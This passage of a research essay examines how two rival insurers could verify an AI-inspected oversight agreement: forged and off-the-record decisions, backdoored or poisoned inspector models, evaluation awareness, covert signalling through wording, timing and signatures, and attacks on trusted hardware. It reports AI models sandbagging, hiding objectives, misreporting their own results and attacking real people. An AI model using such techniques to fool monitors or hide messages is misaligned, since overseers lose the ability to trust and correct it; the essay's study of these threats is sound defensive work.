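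These figures don't measure accuracy, because all the transcripts came from tests. A model that always suspected a test would score 100%, but it would also accuse every honest insurer of faking its archive. Forethought's experiment would therefore have to include real archives and count the false alarms.

Tests of the AI inspector should also include archives that are mostly real. The inspected party would have no reason to fake a whole company's records when it could add 10,000 invented notes to 990,000 genuine records. An AI that was very good at spotting an entirely fake archive might still miss the invented notes.

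### Contests between forgers and inspectors

Researchers could measure how much protection these defences give by running a contest with the small claims teams from the experiment described earlier. One group would forge records so that managers who had signed whatever the AI recommended appeared to have made the decisions themselves. Another group would run AI inspectors and try to tell these teams from the ones whose managers had really decided. After each round, the forgers would learn which archives had failed to fool the inspectors and try again.

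The injection contest is a good template because it gave attackers feedback and made them hide what they had done. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, and repeating the contest is useful because models and attacks change quickly. But the prizes in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe totalled $40,000, while A could save almost $150,000 a quarter by inventing its notes. A contest for forgers would need larger prizes to attract as much effort as A might make.

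The organisers should vary the inspectors' access. Some would get only the team's own records, some would also get signed data from outside, and some could interview the managers as well. If the inspectors caught half of 60 forged archives after the forgers had adapted, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the true rate would very probably be above the one third that deters cheating in the simple game. As in the trials with planted violations, they would also have to clear about 60 genuine archives without a mistake. If they succeeded only with outside data or interviews, A and B would have to write those into the agreement. If the forgers usually fooled them even with that extra access, a manager's notes would be very weak evidence.

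## Decisions moved off the record

Keeping a decision off the record is easier than forging 10,000 notes, which takes planning. An inspector cannot read a phone call, an automatically deleted chat or a remark in a corridor. In the imagined inspection of insurer A, the director wrote to a manager to stop him reversing the AI's denials, but could have given the instruction aloud.

People who expect others to read their records often move decisions off the record. They talk instead of writing, use their own phones or set messages to disappear. Some copy in a lawyer whose advice they don't need, hoping to keep the conversation secret. *eDiscovery Advantage* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Winston & Strawn, noted that many US courts were having to deal with lost text and WeChat messages.

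### How Google's staff avoided leaving records

Three US antitrust cases against Google show how a large company can move decisions off the record for years. In *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, the economist Edelman describes a 2008 memo from Kent Walker, a senior Google lawyer. It warned employees against putting frank ideas in documents that opponents might use against the company, and announced that Google would keep certain chats for less time. Google's search team was told in a 2011 presentation to avoid mentioning market share or dominance and to avoid metaphors about war or sport.

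Google's chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone had turned the history setting on. When lawsuits began, Google let employees decide which chats to keep. One of them, Margaret Lam, testified that she had "no idea" what was relevant. She had asked a colleague to turn history off so that there would be no "trail of us talking about waivers".

That request survived, as did many others. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* reports on a list of them that the US government filed in court. An inspector at A could look for similar signs, such as a director writing "call me" just before a manager stops disagreeing with the AI. Such signs would suggest that a conversation took place, but wouldn't show what anyone said.

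### How three judges treated the missing chats

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store. Judge James Donato found that Google had deliberately failed to preserve relevant chats. He told the jury that it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, which is called an adverse inference. He later wrote that he could have required the jury to assume this but had taken "the conservative approach" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law*, 2024). The jury found unanimously for Epic, but it had also heard 45 witnesses and had more than 300 documents before it, so nobody can tell how much the missing chats mattered.

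In the government's case over Google's search engine, the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* asked Judge Amit Mehta to presume that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google and that the company had meant to keep its monopoly. It also asked him to stop Google from arguing that a lack of evidence meant there was nothing to find. Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024 but imposed no sanction for the chats. According to JD Supra's *Antitrust Sanctions*, he had enough evidence without them and considered Google's intent irrelevant to the claims. He warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own peril".

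Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in the case over Google's advertising technology. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes her criticism of the company's "systematic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence. She said this might deserve sanctions but imposed none when she found Google liable in April 2025 on the evidence that remained. In September 2026 she refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

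Mehta and Brinkema did not need the chats because contracts and other documents proved the case. B would often have no such alternative. If the question is whether a manager had real power to overrule the AI, what her director told her may be the main evidence.

The American rule on lost electronic records would not help B much either. It lets a court draw an adverse inference only if a party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and it covers only records that once existed. It would not cover an order that a director gave by phone and nobody recorded. A and B would therefore need a duty to create records as well as a duty to keep them.

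### Penalties for bankers' private messages

US financial regulators have punished firms for missing messages much more consistently. Securities firms must keep their employees' business messages, but for years many bankers used WhatsApp and personal texts. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). By autumn 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, and the CFTC had imposed more than $1 billion.

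The regulators did not have to show that the messages concealed wrongdoing, because failing to keep them was itself the offence. This makes the rule easy to enforce, but it also punishes people who were only arranging lunch with a client and ended up discussing business. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, called for a new approach in September 2024. Uyeda became acting chairman the following January, which made another campaign on that scale less likely.

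In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission changed their standard letters and document demands to explicitly mention disappearing messages and workplace chat tools. They said this clarified an existing duty to preserve records. That duty generally begins only when a company faces or expects an investigation or lawsuit, but A's would have to begin on the day it signed the agreement with B.

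### Whether hidden delegation is easier to hide

Heavy use of AI normally leaves prompts, logs and bills. A could avoid these by running a model on a machine it left off its inventory. If each of the quarter's 10,000 denials took 10,000 tokens, a machine processing 1,000 tokens a second would finish them in about 28 hours. Someone could then read the answers to managers over the phone, which would take about 83 hours at 30 seconds each.

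Such a machine would be hard to find. Scher writes that running a model takes relatively few chips, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster equivalent to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The claim files would be easier to trace, because somebody would have to copy 10,000 of them out of A's system.

However, A does not need a secret machine. Its agreement with B allows an AI to make recommendations, so prompts and bills are not evidence of a violation. A only has to hide the order not to overrule the AI, and a director could give that order to 30 managers in 30 short calls.

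The order would still affect thousands of decisions, and patterns such as the manager's 350 straight approvals would stay in the records. This safeguard is weaker for governments, because the decisions that most worry a rival are rare. An aide could consult a model on a laptop and pass its recommendation to a minister, and a single decision made this way would leave no pattern in the records.

People who hear a spoken order can also report it. If each of A's 30 managers had an independent 2% chance of reporting the order in any quarter, the chance that at least one did so would be 45% within a quarter and 91% within a year. Rewards might raise those odds. Scher points to the SEC's whistleblower programme, which offers 10% to 30% of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. However, a state can make reporting far more dangerous than an insurer can.

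### Requiring a record of every decision

A and B could require each manager to write a short note when she decides a claim, listing what she read, what the AI recommended, her reasons and anyone who had spoken to her about the case. The last item matters most, because a manager who left out her director's call would be making a false statement under her own name. At five minutes each, 10,000 notes would take 833 hours and cost about $50,000 at $60 an hour, a third of what a 15-minute review of each denial would cost. The notes could be false, like invented records of deliberation, but A would need its managers' help to keep the call out of them.

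Scher suggests asking at least five employees from different parts of an organisation to regularly sign statements that it is following the rules. He thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat.

The agreement could also cover personal phones. A federal court in northern California required a company to hand over texts from employees' own devices because its employment agreements gave it the legal right to obtain them, according to Sidley's *August's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024). A and B could put similar terms in their managers' contracts, though this might encourage managers to talk in person instead. For high-risk AI researchers, Scher considers secured workplaces that ban personal devices, along with checks on network activity and door records. These measures would be reasonable in a nuclear command centre but excessive in a claims department,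 and staff could still have unrecorded conversations.

### Reconstructing a decision against the clock

A company may have a good policy on records and still be unable to explain a particular decision. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes testing this with timed exercises. An examiner picks one recent case, and staff have to assemble a file that an outsider can follow from start to finish. The file contains:

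- what went into the AI system, what came out, what people changed and what action followed, all with times;
- which version of the model was running, with its instructions and main settings;
- where the most important information came from;
- who was responsible for the review, what they checked and who approved any later changes to the system.

The article suggests a 72-hour limit as a starting point, adjusted for the risk. It treats failure as a weakness to fix and retest rather than as proof of wrongdoing.

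Suppose the inspector picks 20 of A's denials at random each quarter. If A cannot reconstruct 10% of its denials, there is an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If A cannot reconstruct 1%, the chance is only 18%. The drills would therefore reveal a general habit of keeping decisions off the record, but would usually miss it if A did this only in a few special cases. The deadline also gives people who are cheating less time to agree on a story.

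### Comparing records with decisions

The inspector could also check whether A's managers write as much as their work would normally require. Scher similarly suggests comparing an organisation's records with visible results such as product releases.

Suppose A's managers sent one another 40,000 messages about claims in the quarter before the agreement and 10,000 in the quarter after it, while the number of denials stayed at 10,000. The managers may have started talking by phone, they may have had less to discuss because the AI was deciding, or A may have bought software that made most of the messages unnecessary. Phone bills, which list calls but not their content, could help the inspector choose between these explanations.

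An insurer planning to cheat could defeat this test by moving conversations to the phone a year before signing, so that the "normal" volume was already low. Comparing A with B would help if the two insurers worked in similar ways.

### When "could not determine" should count against A

If this verdict had no consequences, a cheat who received it every quarter would score 4 each time in the simple game at the start, instead of the 3 it would score by being honest.

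A moderate fine could change that. If the verdict lowers the inspected party's score by 1.2 points, and an honest insurer receives it in one quarter out of ten, the honest insurer scores 2.88 on average and the cheat scores 2.8. Ending the agreement after a single such verdict would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also end an honest insurer's agreement after two and a half years on average.

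B also has to decide how much a verdict of "could not determine" should change its view of A. Suppose again that 20 of 100 insurers like A are cheating, and that half of the cheats and a tenth of the honest insurers receive this verdict. That makes ten cheats and eight honest insurers, so if A receives it, B should raise its estimate of the chance that A is cheating from 20% to 56%. If gaps in the records arise independently each quarter, a second such verdict in a row would raise the estimate to 86%. But if the same insurers fail again for the same reasons, such as an old filing system, the second verdict would not change the estimate. A and B should therefore give an insurer time to repair its records after the first verdict, which would make a second much harder to excuse.

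The verdict should count against A if A had a duty to keep the missing record, controlled it and did not produce it when the inspector asked. It should not count against A if A's records are complete but ambiguous, or if an outside phone company lost the data. B cannot tell which case applies from the verdict alone, so the inspector would have to apply the rule itself. The inspector could tell A privately what was missing and allow 72 hours to respond. If A and B made record-keeping part of their agreement, an unexplained refusal could lead to a verdict of "not compliant".

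Even honest managers will forget to write some notes. If they forget 1%, about 100 will be missing each quarter, and chance would seldom push that above 130. Nearly all honest insurers would therefore stay within a limit of 130, but a dishonest insurer could also omit the notes on 130 denials worth at least $1.3 million without exceeding it. The inspector should therefore check which managers and claims the missing notes involve. Forgetfulness would probably affect most managers and all sizes of claim, whereas deliberate omissions might cluster around one director's team.

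### What stricter records do to candour

People may stop saying what they think when they know that others will read their words. In 1993 members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that there were transcripts of their meetings, which the public would eventually read. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members also came better prepared, so the change had benefits as well.

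Open disagreement is some of the best evidence that people are making the decisions, so a loss of candour would be a particular problem for A and B. A manager who is afraid to write "I'm not sure the AI is right" may drop the objection or raise it by phone, and in either case the inspector sees agreement. A and B could reduce the fear by promising that nobody will use an honest doubt against the person who wrote it, but this would work only if managers believed the promise.

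### Testing whether the duty changes behaviour

The banks provide only limited evidence. Employees at more than 100 firms broke a decades-old rule requiring the firms to keep messages. Much of that conduct took place before the first large penalty, so it shows that a rule alone may achieve little, but it doesn't show whether fines work. Researchers could learn more by comparing the number of messages on approved apps before and after each bank's settlement, using banks that regulators had not yet charged as a control group.

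Researchers could run a cleaner test with the small claims teams from the earlier experiments. They would require half of the teams, chosen at random, to document every decision and take part in reconstruction drills. They would then count written messages and phone calls in all the teams, and ask readers of each team's records to judge which managers had really decided. If the requirement produced more notes but also more calls, the important conversations might have moved to the phone. The requirement would be worthwhile only if readers of the documented teams' records were better at telling who had made the decisions.

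## Who trains and audits the inspector

Even if insurers A and B agreed on which records to keep, they might not agree on a model to read them. Whoever trains the inspector could teach it to clear one insurer or accuse the other. Remote attestation would show B that the agreed model had run, but not what its makers had trained it to do.

### Where the model could come from

| Source of the model | Who could corrupt it | Who could notice |
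|---|---|---|
| One of the insurers | That insurer | The other, if it can examine the model and how it was trained |
| A neutral company | The company, or anyone who bribes, hacks or compels its staff | Both insurers, as far as the company lets them look |
| Joint training | Either insurer, through the data it supplies | The other, by watching the training |
| An open-weight model, which anyone can download | Its developer, or someone who slipped documents into its training data | Anyone with the skill to examine it |
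| One inspector from each insurer | Each insurer could corrupt its own | Both, when the verdicts differ |

A neutral company is the obvious choice to train the inspector for two insurers, since neither is likely to train large models itself. The insurers would still want to know whether one of them was a much bigger customer of that company. Shumailov and colleagues suggest having a neutral party host the model under clear rules on access and disputes. The US and Chinese governments would struggle to find a neutral party, because most developers of the strongest models are American or Chinese.

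Even if A and B trained the inspector jointly, which sounds fairest, they would probably further train an existing model, because a capable one is very expensive to build from nothing. They would then also have to trust that model's original developer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that trust between states will probably require them to verify every layer of technology and procedure that an agreement depends on.

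If each insurer supplied its own inspector, both inspectors could read A's records in the sealed environment. The agreement would then need a rule for when the inspectors disagree. Suppose each inspector catches 80% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of honest insurers, and their mistakes are independent. The last two columns show what happens if one insurer rigs its own inspector.

| A is "not compliant" if | Cheating A caught | Honest A accused | Cheating A caught, if A's inspector always clears it | Honest A accused, if B's inspector always accuses it |
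|---|---|---|---|---|
| either inspector accuses it | 96% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| both accuse it | 64% | 0.25% | 0% | 5% |
| two of three accuse it, with a neutral third | 90% | 0.7% | 64% | 10% |

If one accusation is enough, B can condemn A whenever it likes, but if two are required, A has a veto. A neutral third inspector limits the damage either can do, but governments would again have to find someone neutral to supply it. They could instead send disagreements between the inspectors to a team of people.

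### Backdoors that testing cannot find

An inspector that always cleared A would soon look suspicious, but one with a backdoor could behave normally until it encountered a trigger that only A knew.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could secretly sell customers a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

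A's trigger could be a pattern of wording. If a memo has 40 places where either of two words would do, there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to write it. If only one version triggered the backdoor, a million random tests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power. One of their methods, which works on any model, adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input and changes the answer if it finds one. Without the secret key, nobody could feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even someone who had seen several such inputs could not make a new one. This assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the examiner can only query the model, not look inside it.

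Their stronger result holds even if the examiner has the training data and the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure, and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The proof assumes certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. It covers two simple kinds of network, which are very different from the language models A and B would use.

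Further training might not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to the input can help, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

A and B would do better to control the training. They could generate the random numbers together, as follows:

1. A picks a secret number and sends B its hash, which commits A to the number without revealing it.
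2. B picks a number and sends it to A.
3. A reveals its number, and B checks it against the hash.
4. They combine the two numbers, and treat a refusal to reveal as a breach.

Neither insurer can then choose the result alone. B could check that the training followed the plan by rerunning randomly chosen parts of the training, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving a whole training run was done honestly takes considerably more work than the training itself. Protecting a client is also much harder when the client relies on the trainer for expertise as well as computing power, as the insurers probably would.

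### Poisoned training data

Someone who never touches the training procedure can still plant a backdoor by poisoning the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and teaching a model to give a convincing false verdict might take more documents. But if A supplied half the data for a jointly trained inspector, it could easily hide a few hundred poisoned documents in its share.

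Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that defenders have a better chance against backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, such as "compliant" on a file that should fail. The attack works only if the model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used could learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

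Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters supported this. When the secret key was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a key designed to be cryptographically hard, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The result does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights or planted through the random numbers. It also assumes the defender already has examples of triggers, which in practice come from deliberate attacks on the model or from investigating an incident. B might have to catch A using the backdoor before working out the rule.

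### Auditing a model for hidden aims

A corrupted inspector might pursue a general aim, such as protecting A, whenever it could do so unnoticed, rather than respond to a single trigger. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a similar hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

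An inspector could also overlook violations on purpose. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. Training the models on a single correct answer brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had hidden abilities.

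These exercises suggest that auditors need to see much more than a model's answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they also need to be present during development, with the same access as employees, because tests of the finished model can miss problems that arose earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it tests AI models as a business and is becoming an embedded evaluator. Its advice still suits A and B, because poisoned data is easier to find before training than after.

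Outside auditors have often had much less access. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, though they expect different terms in future. In the report, Anthropic argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models is low. A rival would worry most about this risk and would be unlikely to trust the developer's own assessment of it.

### An open model lets A rehearse

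Shumailov and colleagues point out that to verify everything that runs in a sealed environment, the parties need to see all the code and the model's weights. In practice, this means using an open model, but anyone with a copy can use it to develop inputs that fool it.

A could try thousands of versions of a memo on its own copy of the inspector until one produced "compliant", and B would see only the final version. At the 0.5% success rate assumed earlier for injections, 1,000 attempts would give A a 99% chance of at least one success.

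Keeping the model closed prevents this, but B would then be relying on a file it couldn't examine. A matching hash would show that the file had not changed since the insurers agreed on it, but not that it was free of backdoors at that point. Letting each insurer's experts study the weights in a secure room doesn't fully solve the problem, because A's experts could look for weaknesses to exploit while B's looked for backdoors. Shumailov and colleagues include an initial check for known backdoors in their proposal, but they assume that somebody has already done it.

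They do suggest a compromise for private code, in which a public model checks the code against the user's concerns and reports the result. They call this a soft guarantee because the public model could miss something.

The insurers could also wait until the quarter ended and then choose an open model that had come out in the meantime, since the daily hashes would stop A from changing its records later. A could not have rehearsed its memos against a model it did not yet have, although a trick that fooled older models might still work. But nobody would have had long to check the new model for backdoors.

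### When the inspector and the claims AI are related

The AI that recommends A's denials might come from the same company as the inspector, or even be the same model. That company would then be checking how a customer used its own product, and might prefer not to find that managers had blindly followed the AI's recommendations.

The inspector might also be too easily persuaded by text like its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. This preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. If A's AI invented a manager's reasons for a denial, a related inspector might find them more convincing than an unrelated one would.

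Those models are old, and summaries differ from claim notes. A and B could run their own test by having several AI models write invented notes in the same style and checking whether the inspector more often cleared notes by models from its own family. They could also ban any inspector related to the AI either of them uses, though this would leave fewer models to choose from.

Unrelated models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. The figures for two or three inspectors in the earlier table are optimistic because they assume independent mistakes.

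Shared weaknesses become more dangerous if many rivals use the same model. Suppose 50 pairs of insurers have agreements that rely on inspectors, and each model has a 1% chance per year of someone finding a reliable way to fool it. An average of 0.5 agreements would fail each year whether the pairs used 50 different models or one, but with one model all 50 would fail together. Attackers would also try much harder to fool a model that 50 agreements depended on.

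### Why good test results may not predict conduct

A and B would test any inspector before using it, but the inspector might behave better because it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one of the institute's alignment tests, in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in such a test.

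Suspecting a test need not have changed what the model did. In the worst case, though, an inspector always behaves well when it suspects a test. If such an inspector passed 100 tests but suspected 96 of them, only the other four would give A and B evidence about its behavior in real inspections. Four clean results would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with misconduct in up to 53% of real inspections. If all 100 results were informative, the limit would be 3%.

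How much awareness affects behaviour is harder to say. cheema complains that Anthropic measured Mythos 5.2's awareness but gave little or no estimate of its effect on the model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this effect on Claude Fable 5.2, a version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, chosen because the model was known to cheat on it, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

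peralice also came close to missing some of the cheating. Fable 5.2's explanations made the automatic graders look mistaken, until a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A and B should therefore check an inspector's findings against the records rather than rely on its account of them.

An inspector could make the opposite mistake and treat a real inspection as a simulation. In July 2026, during a security test by UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results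 in models from other companies. An inspector's answers about how it would treat A's records may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat them.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models knowing they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

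A partial remedy would be to mix mock archives with the real ones throughout the agreement. An inspector that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would then have a reason to behave well every time, provided it could not tell the mock archives from the real ones.

### Looking inside the inspector

Auditors can also examine what happens inside a model as it works. This is becoming more important, because models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. UK AISI has found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Anthropic models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

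That finding appears in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. The team had hoped to explain a model's workings completely, but this has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises research that could improve safety within about 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on them. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

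Such a tool could give A and B a useful warning, for instance if the inspector's internal activity suggested that it was trying to protect A. A clean reading would be much weaker evidence that the inspector was impartial. The tool also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a company with a closed model might refuse to give, and the insurers would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the tool.

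### A contest to find each other's backdoors

Rivals could find out how far to trust a shared model by trying to deceive each other. Each would receive copies of the same model, plant backdoors in some and train the rest honestly. The other side would then try to identify the backdoored copies. The organisers should vary the examiners' access, so that some could only query the models, some would also have the weights, and some would have the training data or have watched the training.

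If B examined 20 backdoored models and found none of the backdoors, its true detection rate would very probably be below 14%. If A did as badly, even with full access, neither should accept a model that the other had helped to train. They would have to use separate inspectors, find a supplier they both trusted or rely on people.

Finding all 20 would put B's detection rate above 86%, but only for the kinds of backdoor that A was willing to reveal. An insurer might not have a better method in reserve, but a government's intelligence agency probably would, and it would have a strong reason to save its best one for the real inspector.

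## What a verdict can leak

Even if insurers A and B find an inspector that neither has tampered with, B learns something about A's business from each verdict, as well as whether A kept its promise. B could learn much more if the verdicts came with reasons, or if someone broke into the machine that reads A's records.

### How much three possible answers can carry

Each verdict carries at most about 1.6 bits, so the twenty verdicts from five years of quarterly inspections carry at most about 32 bits. They would usually carry less, because B can often predict them. If A is "compliant" in 90% of quarters and receives each of the other two verdicts in 5%, the average verdict carries 0.57 bits, and twenty carry about 11.

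A valuable secret can be short enough to leak despite these limits. Suppose A's fraud scores run from 0 to 1,000, and A treats a claim as suspected fraud if it scores above 620. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range in which that threshold might lie. Seven answers can divide the range into 128 parts, which locates the threshold to within eight points, or less than 1% of the range.

B could not ask for the threshold openly, but it might disguise the question. Suppose A sends senior managers only the claims it suspects are fraudulent. B asks whether a senior manager decided every claim that scored above 500. If the verdict is "not compliant", B learns that the threshold is higher than 500. B asks about 750 the next quarter and 625 the quarter after that. After seven quarters, it knows that the threshold is between 617 and 625.

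The improvement in B's chance of guessing a particular secret is a better measure of leakage than bits. One verdict can at most triple that chance, for example from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. Each further verdict triples the limit again, so after seven verdicts the limit no longer protects a secret with 1,000 possible values.

B can also combine verdicts with what it already knows. If B knows that A replaced its claims software in March, and A then receives "could not determine" twice in a row, B might guess that the change went badly. No restriction on the questions would prevent this.

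### Limits on what B can ask, and when it hears

B's search for the threshold works because B chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. If A and B agreed on seven such questions before the first inspection, the answers would divide the range into only eight parts, and B would know the threshold only to within 125 points.

A cap on the number of questions also helps, but it has to limit the total asked about A by all its rivals combined. Otherwise, if A had agreements with seven rivals, each could ask one question and they could share the answers.

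Reporting a year late would let some of A's secrets go out of date, but in the simple game at the start, a cheat would score 4 instead of 1 in every quarter that the delay kept B from finding out. Pooling four quarters into one annual verdict cuts the most that verdicts can leak in a year from 6.3 bits to 1.6 and keeps B from linking a verdict to a particular month, but it also delays news of any cheating. A and B could pool their verdicts with those of eight other insurers, which would hide A's secrets well but also hide which of the ten had cheated.

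### Why noise blurs the verdict too

The inspector could also protect A by adding random errors to its verdicts. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures how much protection such errors give. Take any two archives, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record. A procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

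Under differential privacy, a smaller *ε* means the output can depend less on any one record. This is a problem when a single violation breaks the contract, because the evidence may be one message, and a small *ε* requires the verdict to be almost as likely without that message as with it.

The simplest method is to reverse the verdict at random with a fixed probability. The table assumes that the inspector gives only two verdicts, that it would always be right without these reversals, and that B initially believes there is a 20% chance that A is cheating.

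| *ε* | Chance that the reported verdict is true | Chance of cheating after "compliant" | After "not compliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 18% | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 8% | 40% |
| 3 | 95% | 1% | 83% |

In the first row, the verdict protects A's records well but gives B almost no information. The protection weakens with each further verdict because the values of *ε* add up. Twenty verdicts at *ε* = 1 have a total *ε* of 20, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

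Noise is less of a problem when the verdict depends on a count. Suppose the agreement allowed up to 100 nominal approvals in 10,000 denials, and each record affected only one denial. With *ε* = 1, the inspector could add random noise, typically about one, to its count before comparing it with the limit. The noise would obscure whether any single denial was nominal, but an insurer with 500 nominal approvals would almost never pass.

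But that protects one customer's file, not A's fraud threshold, which affects thousands of files. To hide a policy that changes the count by 1,000, the noise would have to be about that large, and it could then also hide 500 nominal approvals. A director's order to follow the AI is also a company-wide policy, so noise strong enough to hide A's policies would hide the violation B most wants to find.

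### Reasons, timing and hidden signals

An insurer that contests a verdict will want reasons, but every sentence of explanation is another chance to leak secrets. A two-page report might have 100 places where either of two wordings would do. A corrupted inspector could use those choices to send B 100 bits, about what 63 verdicts can carry. Seven bits would be enough to send the fraud threshold, and the report would look ordinary to anyone who didn't know the code.

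The output monitor that Duddu and He built is unlikely to catch this. They did test indirect leaks, with queries that asked a model to describe a secret or spell it out. Without defences, the models leaked something in 15% to 100% of their answers. With both adversarial training and the monitor, they did so in 1% to 5%. Adversarial training alone sometimes increased leakage, in one model from 67% to 89% on the database task, though the monitor then removed most of it. But the AI that judged these answers checked the text for secrets, and it could not have recognised a code that the inspector and B had agreed on beforehand.

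A standard form would help. If the inspector could only tick ten yes-or-no boxes, its reasons would carry at most ten bits.

Even a bare verdict can carry a hidden message in its timing. An inspector that could choose the minute of the day when it reports could send another 10.5 bits. Timing could also let an observer estimate an answer's length, because longer answers take longer to generate. Duddu and He prevented this by making their models produce a fixed number of tokens every time.

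A corrupted inspector could also hide information in the digital signature. Many signature schemes include a random number, so one verdict has a vast number of valid signatures. The inspector could keep signing until the last seven bits of a signature encoded the fraud threshold, which would take about 128 attempts on average. A and B should have a separate, much simpler program sign the verdict and release it at noon on an agreed day.

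### Attacks on the protected chips

These controls depend on nobody being able to see or change what happens inside the sealed environment. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed several ways to do both.

Server chips encrypt the memory of a trusted execution environment, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a device between the memory and the processor that recorded the traffic. They built it from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, and also needed control of the server's operating system. By matching repeated patterns, they extracted a key that Intel's chips use for remote attestation, from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false statements about any program on any computer. They also ran AI software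 with no protection while passing Nvidia's check.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device from $159 of parts that stops some new data from reaching memory. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and doesn't detect the error. An attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and control of the host's software. On Intel machines, the researchers read a protected program's memory and forged its attestation.

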